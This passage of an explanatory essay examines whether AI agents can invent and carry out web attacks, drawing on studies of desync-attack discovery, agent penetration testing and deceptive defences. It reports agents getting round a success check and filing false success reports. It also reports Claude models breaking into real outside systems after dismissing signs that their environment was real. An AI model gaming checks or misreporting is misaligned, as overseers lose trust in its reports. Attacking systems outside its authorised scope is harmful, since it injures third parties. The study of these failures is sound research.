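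Even so, the results are evidence that models can sometimes reach unpublished techniques. At a 5% success rate, 45 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of producing the technique at least once. At 30%, seven attempts would be enough. A tester would still have to identify the right answer, but could easily try each proposed measurement technique on a server whose behaviour they already know.

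Nobody can repeat this exact test on models trained since August, because Kettle has published the answer and built it into a free tool. Other researchers could run the same kind of test with their own unpublished techniques. They could ask a model for a technique without revealing it. A dozen such tests, with the number of attempts reported, would be far more informative than one.

### 30,000 ideas from public documents

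Kettle also built a system, the HTTP Terminator, to look for techniques he didn't know. It focused on desync attacks, which exploit the fact that a front-end server often sends many visitors' requests to the back-end over one shared connection. The back-end then has to separate the requests. If it splits them in the wrong place, part of one visitor's request ends up attached to the next, and people may get responses meant for somebody else.

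PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), Kettle's summary of the project, explains that he chose desync attacks because he was best qualified to judge that subject. After researching them for four years, he would know if the system presented an old technique as new. This expertise was useful because when he simply asked a model for novel attacks, it produced hardly any, and many of its suggestions looked as if they came from his own papers. The best suggestions were also old, but obscure enough that a newcomer would have thought they were new.

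The HTTP Terminator follows Kettle's own research process, which Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, describes as previously "largely intuitive". Kettle divided it into four stages:

- Ideation produces ideas that might work.
- Evaluation tests which of them do.
- Weaponization shows that a working idea can cause real harm on a particular site.
- The cascade uses each discovery as a source of further ideas.

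To generate attack ideas, Kettle gave the system 138 public specifications, which define how web and email software should communicate. The system split them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences, and a model suggested one to five attacks for each, producing 30,000 different candidates. In the arcade, the equivalent would be to give the model one sentence of the manual at a time, such as a note that the machine saves the current score during a power cut, and ask what could go wrong.

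The method uses over-anchoring. The model stays close to its prompt, but the prompt is different each time, so the ideas spread in thousands of directions. Carlini varied the starting file for much the same reason. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), an interview with Kettle, presents the result as proof that AI can do novel research, but warns listeners not to expect it from a single request.

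The system then tested the candidates on websites whose owners allow such testing through bug bounty or similar programmes. It sent an ordinary request that always got the same reply, and checked whether the reply changed when it sent a candidate over a separate connection. A change suggested that one visitor's request was affecting another's. The check didn't specify what the changed reply should look like, so it could detect types of desync that Kettle didn't know existed. The system confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, including some belonging to banks and governments.

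The most successful candidate, which worked on more than 200 websites, came from a sentence about how to process replies. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that sentence. The model's idea for using it was elaborate and failed on every site, but a simpler version worked. The discovery depended on testing many variations, including ones that neither a person nor the model would have favoured.

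There is good evidence that the attacks work. Kettle traced some of them to flaws in widely used products, and the makers of one, Apache Traffic Server, have since fixed a zero-day that the system found. It is harder for anyone else to judge whether the attacks are new. Kettle searched for earlier publications and counted a technique as significant if it worked on several kinds of server, but he was assessing his own system.

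### Beginners' mistakes

The same system did badly at weaponization, which requires more ordinary skill. Kettle connected a coding agent to the tool he uses for this work and described the agent's understanding of desync attacks as "terrible". Even the strongest models made the same mistakes as undertrained new testers. For example, they sent two requests together, got two replies and concluded they had found a flaw, although web servers are supposed to behave this way.

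Agents that avoided this mistake would turn on a setting that had the same misleading effect. Kettle tried to correct this in their instructions, but it didn't work. When he removed the setting, the agents treated it as essential and gave up. He solved the problem by giving them a version of the setting that did nothing. The agents also misunderstood the name of the attack and counted the wrong result as a success.

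PortSwigger has published a guide to distinguishing a desync flaw from a server that is answering several requests normally. The models may not have seen the guide in training, but the distinction is public and can be put into words. Their failure looks more like that of the beginners Mattei and colleagues described, who knew many of the relevant facts but didn't apply them. The failure also means that a model's ability to invent a new attack is little evidence that it can do the routine work around it.

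Fixed code worked better than advice. Kettle split the agents' attack script into two parts and prevented the model from changing the part that decided whether an attack had worked. The agents had to describe what a victim's reply would look like, and at first they sometimes got around the check by giving a description that also matched the reply to the attack itself. Kettle added code to reject each such trick and eventually had no false reports. He also started every step in a fresh session that received only evidence and scripts, so that a mistaken conclusion in one step wouldn't mislead the next.

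Gezgin and colleagues found similar false successes in their demonstrations of Java flaws. Kettle's remedy required an expert who could recognise each false success and write a rule against it, after which the rule worked without the expert. Kettle recommends starting with a model for everything and gradually moving work into fixed code as it becomes clear what the code should do.

With a reliable check in place, agents could also experiment. One attack often failed because two replies arrived too close together, and the only known remedy was to send an enormous number of requests. An agent proposed 16 improvements, and the system tested each of them on every target. Only one worked, but it was a new technique that removed the timing problem. Kettle had expected more of the 16 to work, so his sense of which ideas were promising was also imperfect.

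### A step Kettle took without thinking

Kettle says that he had always performed the cascade "without thinking" and had greatly underestimated its importance. He realised this from the HTTP Terminator's records, which showed the chain of findings behind every discovery. When Thacker and JD tried to automate the work by leaving their hackbot to run alone, they too found that they had been using knowledge they weren't aware of.

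Kettle could now put the step into words. After each discovery, he asks how to detect similar behaviour elsewhere, and whether the cause of that behaviour allows other attacks. In Collins's terms, this part of the skill was relational, because it could be described once somebody noticed it. But while anyone can ask these two questions about any odd result, it is hard to know which results are worth asking about and to find a good answer.

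One chain of discoveries began with a bug in Kettle's own software, which garbled a candidate before sending it. The garbled request made an investment website leak part of its memory. The system flagged the leak only because the site also changed its status code at random. Kettle realised that the system must be triggering other dangerous behaviour without flagging it, so he added a detector for replies that mixed text with unreadable data. This exposed a server that sent two replies to a single request. When he extended the detector to look for more cases, he found a different problem, the zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, through a candidate the model had produced by departing from its instructions.

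Luck played a large part in this, but Kettle also treated an unrelated leak as evidence that his search was too narrow. The model could not have taken that step, however capable it was, because Kettle had hard-coded the detector. He now thinks the system should have read its detection rules from a database, which would have let more of this happen automatically. So people's advantage in the cascade came partly from how he built the system.

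Kettle then tried to automate the cascade. He gave a model the evidence for each finding and asked for possible explanations and any wider consequences. It made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones he could see, even when he pushed it to think bigger. The new attacks it suggested went straight back for testing but led to only a few minor findings. Kettle suspects the original 30,000 candidates had already covered most of them.

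The model also suggested broader ideas, which Kettle reviewed by hand. Two were leads for further research. The third became Shared-Parser Confusion, a new class of vulnerability that arises when a server uses the same code to read requests and replies. The model made the general connection only some of the time. Kettle recognised its importance, partly because it explained odd behaviour he had seen before. The closest published work he found was an attack on Apache's web server, but the attack's discoverer had not extended the idea to other servers.

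Kettle thinks that neither he nor the system would have discovered Shared-Parser Confusion alone. That may be right, but the model produced the central idea, and Kettle picked it out and confirmed it. Another expert might have missed it, and a later model might recognize such an idea without help. To measure how much Kettle added, someone would need to mix the model's good and bad suggestions and compare how well experts, novices and other models tell the good from the bad.

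Kettle's involvement also held the system back. Another bug in his testing software blocked a family of candidates that the system had invented months earlier. He found the bug only after two human collaborators broke into a server that the system should have reached first. Once he fixed the bug, the system found that one of the blocked candidates worked on most of a bank's public infrastructure, and it accidentally obtained one of the bank's live keys.

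### What each view can claim

Those who think models already hold most of a hacker's knowledge can point out that the ideas came from public specifications. An unpublished technique may follow from public documents. A case from June also supports their view. According to TechNadu's *OpenAI Codex Uncovers HTTP/2 Bomb DoS Exploit*, a researcher at Calif had OpenAI's coding agent combine two methods of crashing web servers that had both been public for over a decade. More than 880,000 websites may have been vulnerable to the combination. But published knowledge wasn't enough for the models in Kettle's project, which made elementary mistakes and needed thousands of separate prompts to produce new ideas.

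The claim that models only repeat published techniques can no longer support the view that unwritten knowledge stays with people. The study is consistent with a weaker view, that people are better at choosing a direction. PentesterLab concluded that AI was a research partner rather than a replacement, and described similar experience at the security firm elttam. Researchers at elttam found six ways to run their own code through Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Models helped much more after a person had identified an interesting direction than when asked to find the subtle flaws on their own.

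This advantage may not last. The success rate on Kettle's exam question rose from 0% to 30% with the same inspiration, and OpenAI's Linux agents have since used ten techniques that were new to specialists. People had to examine the exploits to recognise that the techniques were new, but the agents could use them without knowing this. A person's sense of what is important matters more to a researcher building on a discovery than to an attacker who only needs it to work.

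TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that the near-term danger is that AI makes it easy to persist along known attack paths, not that it creates new kinds of attack. Kettle's results suggest that persistence and novelty are less separate than this implies. Much of what was new in them came from the system persistently trying sentences that an expert would have skipped.

The study best supports the view that experts can build their instincts into the software around a model. A plain request for new attacks produced almost nothing, while Kettle's process led to hundreds of vulnerable systems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the process also involved vastly more attempts. Kettle was sure that repeating the plain request 10,000 times wouldn't have worked as well, but he doesn't report trying it. PortSwigger also has an interest in the conclusion, since Hughes uses the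 study to promote the company's Burp AT, a testing product for professionals that combines AI agents with specialised tools.

Kettle has published the system's code and a plan for adapting it to other subjects, which makes a better test possible. If a competent programmer with little knowledge of security can use them to discover new techniques, then the software contains much of Kettle's skill. If only experts succeed, they must still be supplying skill that the software lacks. In discussing Calif's work, PentesterLab warns that new researchers may struggle to acquire that skill if AI does the tasks from which today's experts learned.

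Kettle doesn't expect the approach to work equally well everywhere. He says people should design the evaluation first, since mistakes there ruin everything that follows. He thinks researchers who would rather not compete with AI should choose subjects where ideas are extremely hard to check automatically.

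## Whether models can read a live target and drop a lead

Some ideas are hard to check because trying them can get the attacker thrown out. For example, an attendant who catches a visitor guessing an arcade machine's passcode will not allow a second guess. A tester in that position has to judge what a response means and when they have spent enough time on a lead, which are two of the judgments that practitioners find hardest to explain.

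### Work that nobody can rehearse

Heelan forecast from the QuickJS experiment that tokens may soon matter more than the number of hackers, but with a reservation about tasks that can't be worked out entirely offline. An agent can develop an exploit on its own copy of a program, fail any number of times, and use only the version that works. Heelan's examples of tasks that don't allow this are getting in through an exploit, moving from one machine to another, keeping access and copying data out. At least some of the search has to happen in the real network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

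This weakens the argument from search considerably. In the earlier example, an agent with 200 attempts at 2% each beat an expert with five attempts at 20% each, by 98% to 67%. Now suppose that defenders notice one failed attempt in ten and shut the attacker out when they do. If p is the chance of success per attempt, d the chance that a failure ends the search, and n the number of attempts there is time for, the chance of success is

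p × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

The expert's chance falls only a little, to 58%, but the agent's falls to 17%. More time wouldn't help the agent, because the defenders would almost certainly notice it long before the 200th attempt.

The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. An attacker who can tell which software a target runs may be able to set up a copy and rehearse most of the attack. Mistakes also matter less on some live targets. Kettle's system could try thousands of ideas on real websites because their owners allowed such testing.

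Heelan thought it would be odd if models could write software and run computer systems but never manage these tasks. Heelan suggested watching for the automation of site reliability engineering, the work of keeping a company's systems running, as an early sign. Site reliability engineers can also make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the main database. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated their work. The comparison is useful, but their work is a little easier for models because nobody is trying to catch or deceive the engineer.

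### How long to stay with a lead

Suppose a tester thinks a lead has a 30% chance of being real, and that an hour's work on a real lead pays off 20% of the time. The first hour then has a 6% chance of paying off. Every fruitless hour is evidence against the lead, and after n of them the chance that it is real is

0.3 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7)

| Fruitless hours | Chance that the lead is real | Chance that the next hour pays off |
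|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 26% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.6% |

If a fresh lead offers a 4% chance of success in its first hour, the tester should stay on the current lead for three hours and then switch. The tester only needs to compare the chance of success in the next hour on each lead, because the current lead's chance keeps falling as it fails.

The calculation is easy, but the tester isn't given the numbers it needs. If the lead had started with a 50% chance of being real, the right time to drop it would have been after seven hours. A tester who feels that three hours is enough but can't say why may be judging the odds well or may just be tired.

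The target's responses also affect when to drop a lead. Suppose that after three fruitless hours the tester sees an error message that is three times as likely to appear if the lead is real as if it is not. The chance that the lead is real rises from 18% to about 40%, and the next hour now has an 8% chance of success, which is better than at the start. A tester who misreads the message will therefore drop the lead at the wrong time.

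An attacker using agents has less reason to drop a lead, because a second agent can pursue the new lead while the first continues with the old one. An extra hour on the old lead then uses only tokens, but on a live target it may also get the attacker noticed, which would end the work on every other lead.

### People who moved on and people who stayed

Nosco, Marrero and colleagues write in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020) that hackers tend to choose one program and put a lot of work into it before they have any sign that they will succeed. In November 2019, they compared this strategy with moving quickly between many programs, using two teams of six US Cyber Command staff. For four days, one team worked in depth on two programs from OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers. The other team could choose from about 1,000 OpenWrt programs, and its leader encouraged people to give up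 quickly and pick work they could finish in two hours. Then the teams swapped strategies.

Most of the work was preparing programs for a fuzzer. Nosco and colleagues later ran each fuzzing set-up three times and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team | Strategy | Fuzzing set-ups | Bugs found (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two programs in depth | 8 | 2.7 |
| A | Move on from hard programs | 42 | 31.3 |
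| B | Move on from hard programs | 61 | 43.7 |
| B | Two programs in depth | 12 | 4.0 |

Both teams found at least ten times as many bugs when they moved on as when they worked in depth. They made about five times as many set-ups and found roughly twice as many bugs with each one. They also found flaws that let an attacker write outside a program's proper memory, which they did not find when working in depth.

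One objection is that 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and that the two were harder than average. Nosco and colleagues agree, but say this is why a team shouldn't commit itself to one target. Their reply is fair for a team that will take a bug wherever it finds one, but less useful to a tester whose client has one system and wants to know whether it is safe. The study favoured moving on, and its two team leaders were also investigators, though they say they tried not to let this affect how they led.

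When the novices gave up on a program, they wrote down what had stopped them and passed the program to a queue for more experienced colleagues. This makes sense in terms of the stopping example, since the chance that an hour of work will be productive depends on who is doing it, and a lead that a beginner should drop can still be worth an expert's time.

*Studying Personality and Attacker Behavior in a Deceptive Multi-Stage Capture-the-Flag Environment* (Alasiri and Hasan, 2026), a study at Arizona State University, shows how long people stay on a lead when nobody tells them to move on. Twenty people, 14 of whom had less than a year's experience in security, tried to break into a simulated company system in sessions meant to last at least two hours. One file looked like a backup of the company's passwords, but its own password was so long and random that nobody could have cracked it in time.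 The other way in was a web application with a real flaw.

The 14 participants who started with the file spent a median of 42 minutes on it, and eight said they switched to the web application because they were making no progress. Five of the 14 reached the next stage, compared with four of the six who started with the web application, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Spending forty-two minutes on the password wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the file seemed valuable and an impossible password looks the same as a hard one until the likely guesses run out. The participants who rated themselves as more persistent switched between the two tasks less often, but they typed fewer commands and spent more time idle. Alasiri and Hasan think these participants were studying the system's replies rather than repeating themselves.

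Participants also considered the danger of getting caught. They had read in their instructions that the most valuable assets were more likely to be monitored, and those who began with the web application mostly did so because it seemed safer. But the participants differed in skill, received hints, mostly used AI tools and had little to lose by taking risks. The study therefore provides some evidence of how long beginners stay with a lead, but not of how long an expert should.

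### Agents and professionals on a working network

The closest comparison between people and agents on a live target took place on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test the networks and compared them with several agents over ten hours. They also built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate stage checks their reports. They scored each finding on severity and technical difficulty.

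The best version of ARTEMIS came second, behind one of the professionals. It used several models to supervise and Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. A version that used GPT-5 throughout came seventh out of 15, and six of its 11 reports were valid. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

One of the false reports came from misreading a server's reply. ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the code that web servers send when a request succeeds, and reported that it had logged in. The login had failed, and the code meant only that the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the page in a browser would have seen at once that the login had failed.

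ARTEMIS also left some leads too early. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control page that required no password. ARTEMIS reported some minor faults in the same page and moved on, partly because it couldn't operate a graphical screen. But when Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, it found each one at least once. They concluded that its main weakness was recognising what to look for, not carrying out an attack.

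Agents stopped much sooner in other harnesses. GPT-5 stopped in under 20 minutes when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and beat only two of the professionals. Before Thacker and JD added a loop, their hackbot also finished with a target in about 20 minutes. Since GPT-5 kept going for hours in ARTEMIS, the model can't have been the only cause of the early stopping.

The professionals dropped good leads too. One old server had a management page whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open it. The professionals gave up when their browsers failed, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a command-line tool and broke in. One professional also noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS avoids this by starting a new agent whenever a scan turns up something interesting, and at one point it had eight running.

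The experiment used a real university network, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, which removed most of the penalty for a wrong move. The result shows that agents with 2025 models could find their way around a large, untidy network, but not that they could do so unnoticed.

Cheap models can make it unnecessary to drop leads, at least offline. Writing about Eddie Zhang's phpIPAM test in July 2026, PentesterLab pointed out that another hour on local hardware costs little more than electricity, so a model can return to weak findings that a person would have abandoned. Zhang's harness later found an unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours. But it was reading source code, which, unlike a live target, doesn't change its responses or alert anyone to the testing.

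### Estimating how hard a lead will be

The most direct evidence that agents have trouble stopping comes from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 200 failed attempts by five systems, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned poorly. Some agents forgot a password they had found earlier, or completed individual steps without connecting them. In 16% of all failures, the agent committed to one path too early, and in another 12% it balanced exploring and attacking poorly, for example by gathering information and never using it. Deng and colleagues attribute all of these planning failures to the agents' inability to tell whether a path will take three steps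 or 30, which experienced testers judge by intuition.

Their remedy is to give the agent an explicit estimate of difficulty:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps remaining, compared with the other open paths, and E is the strength of the evidence. C is the share of the model's working memory already in use, and S is the success rate on this path, adjusted so that a few failures don't reduce it to zero. When difficulty stays above 0.8 after several attempts, the agent drops the path but may return to it if it finds a new password that could help.

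Suppose a path looks longer than any other (H = 1), rests on speculation (E = 0.3) and has failed four times (S = 0.17). When the model's memory is half full, the difficulty is 0.78 and the agent may continue. The difficulty rises to 0.82 when the memory is 70% full, and the agent should then drop the path, even though the target hasn't changed. An agent may therefore have a good reason to abandon a lead that a person with a notebook would keep.

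Deng and colleagues also tested how well a model can estimate the number of steps remaining. GPT-4o's estimates were off by about four steps on average, but it ranked paths by length fairly well. That is encouraging because choosing between leads requires only the ranking, though deciding to stop altogether requires a more accurate estimate.

Adding these estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% but left the rate of tool failures unchanged. The complete system also had better tools and a separate record of what it had found. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved up to 91% of 104 web challenges, compared with about 60% for the best older system. On a practice company network, it took over four of five machines, while older systems took over at most two. Better tools alone raised the web challenge score from 54% to 68%, so the estimates account for only part of the improvement.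 The result still fits the view that builders can supply an expert's judgment, since a formula with four rough inputs seems to have replaced some of it.

A larger test appears to contradict this diagnosis. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, ran 19 models dating from June 2024 to December 2025 on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known flaw alongside one or three programs without any. The agent received the server's address and ordinary security tools, and had to gain control within about 40 minutes or 40 steps.

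Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview highest and Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. Sound programs running alongside the flawed one distracted the models very little. Average success was only about 7% higher with one such program than with three. Luo and colleagues attribute the strongest models' remaining failures mainly to inadequate tools and clumsy use of them rather than poor reasoning.

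The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ in length. Deng and colleagues also found that better tools would fix 68% of failures on web challenges that take one to three steps. On the company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures came from planning. A server with two to four programs offers few leads to choose between, and the agent's tools include ready-made attacks for known flaws.

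Luo and colleagues counted a server as beaten if any of three attempts worked, and they reset everything between attempts. An attacker on a live target may get only one attempt. Gemini's 69% success rate over three attempts would mean about 33% for a single attempt if it had the same chance on every server, or 69% if it always beat some servers and never beat the others. The true figure must lie between the two. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) uses 100 trials per model on one unchanged target to measure how reliably each model succeeds, because earlier studies had tested only whether a model can succeed.

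Newer models can follow much longer chains of steps. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. That counts against Deng and colleagues' expectation that stronger models alone won't remove the planning problem. But one completed simulation doesn't show how many wrong turns the model took or whether a watchful defender would have stopped it.

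Heelan's list of live tasks includes keeping access to a system after a break-in, which is still difficult for models. In *CyberPersistBench* (September 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 77 of 203 such tasks, or 38%, with three attempts at each. GLM-5.2 completed 64 in one general-purpose harness and 66 in another, so the choice of harness made almost no difference in this case.

### False replies and real surroundings

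A defender can also make a good lead look like a dead end. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this. (This is a different team from the one at Cisco that trained a model on exploits.) It ran five models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and four from Chinese companies (Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), against a practice online shop with known flaws. In half of the 450 runs, a program between the agent and the shop altered certain replies after the shop had carried out the request, so an attack could work without the agent seeing that it had.

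A run counted as a success only if the agent found proof of the flaw and reported it with that proof.

| What the altered replies hid | Success with genuine replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| That an attack on the shop's database had worked | 44% | 0% |
| That the agent was reading another customer's basket | 45% | 40% |
| Secret data inside a login token | 84% | 59% |

The alterations in the second and third cases were temporary. The third look at the basket and the next login both gave genuine results. In the first case, every attempt of the usual kind seemed to fail, however often the agent repeated it, but the same request written differently would have got a genuine reply.

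None of the five models found it. Compared with the matching genuine runs, the agents took a median of 14 more actions in the first case, and nine more of their actions were repeats. They changed their approach in 19 of the 75 runs, but this never produced proof. Doubling the time made no difference in a smaller follow-up, although allowing more actions might have.

A good rule for stopping wouldn't have helped these agents. Each false failure lowers the apparent chance that the lead is real, so even an agent that calculated that chance perfectly would drop a real flaw. It needs a reason to doubt the replies themselves. Happe and Cito's testers face a milder version of the problem when a shop returns a page and they can't tell whose data it contains. Chen and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows whether an expert would have noticed the trick. Bhat and colleagues' professional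 red teamers also tended to believe a server's false signs of a flaw.

The opposite mistake is to ignore true replies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside companies' real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given the models internet access. They saw evidence that their environment was real, discounted it and carried on.

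The instructions were wrong, and a person given them might also have believed them for a while. But a penetration tester has permission to attack only certain systems, and must stop if a target turns out not to be one of them, even when the lead is about to succeed. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, no agent left the permitted network, though a researcher watched each one throughout and could have shut it down. Models trained mostly on contests and simulations seldom encounter a target they should leave alone. That may have taught them to treat signs of a real system as part of the exercise, although the incidents alone aren't enough to show that training was the cause.
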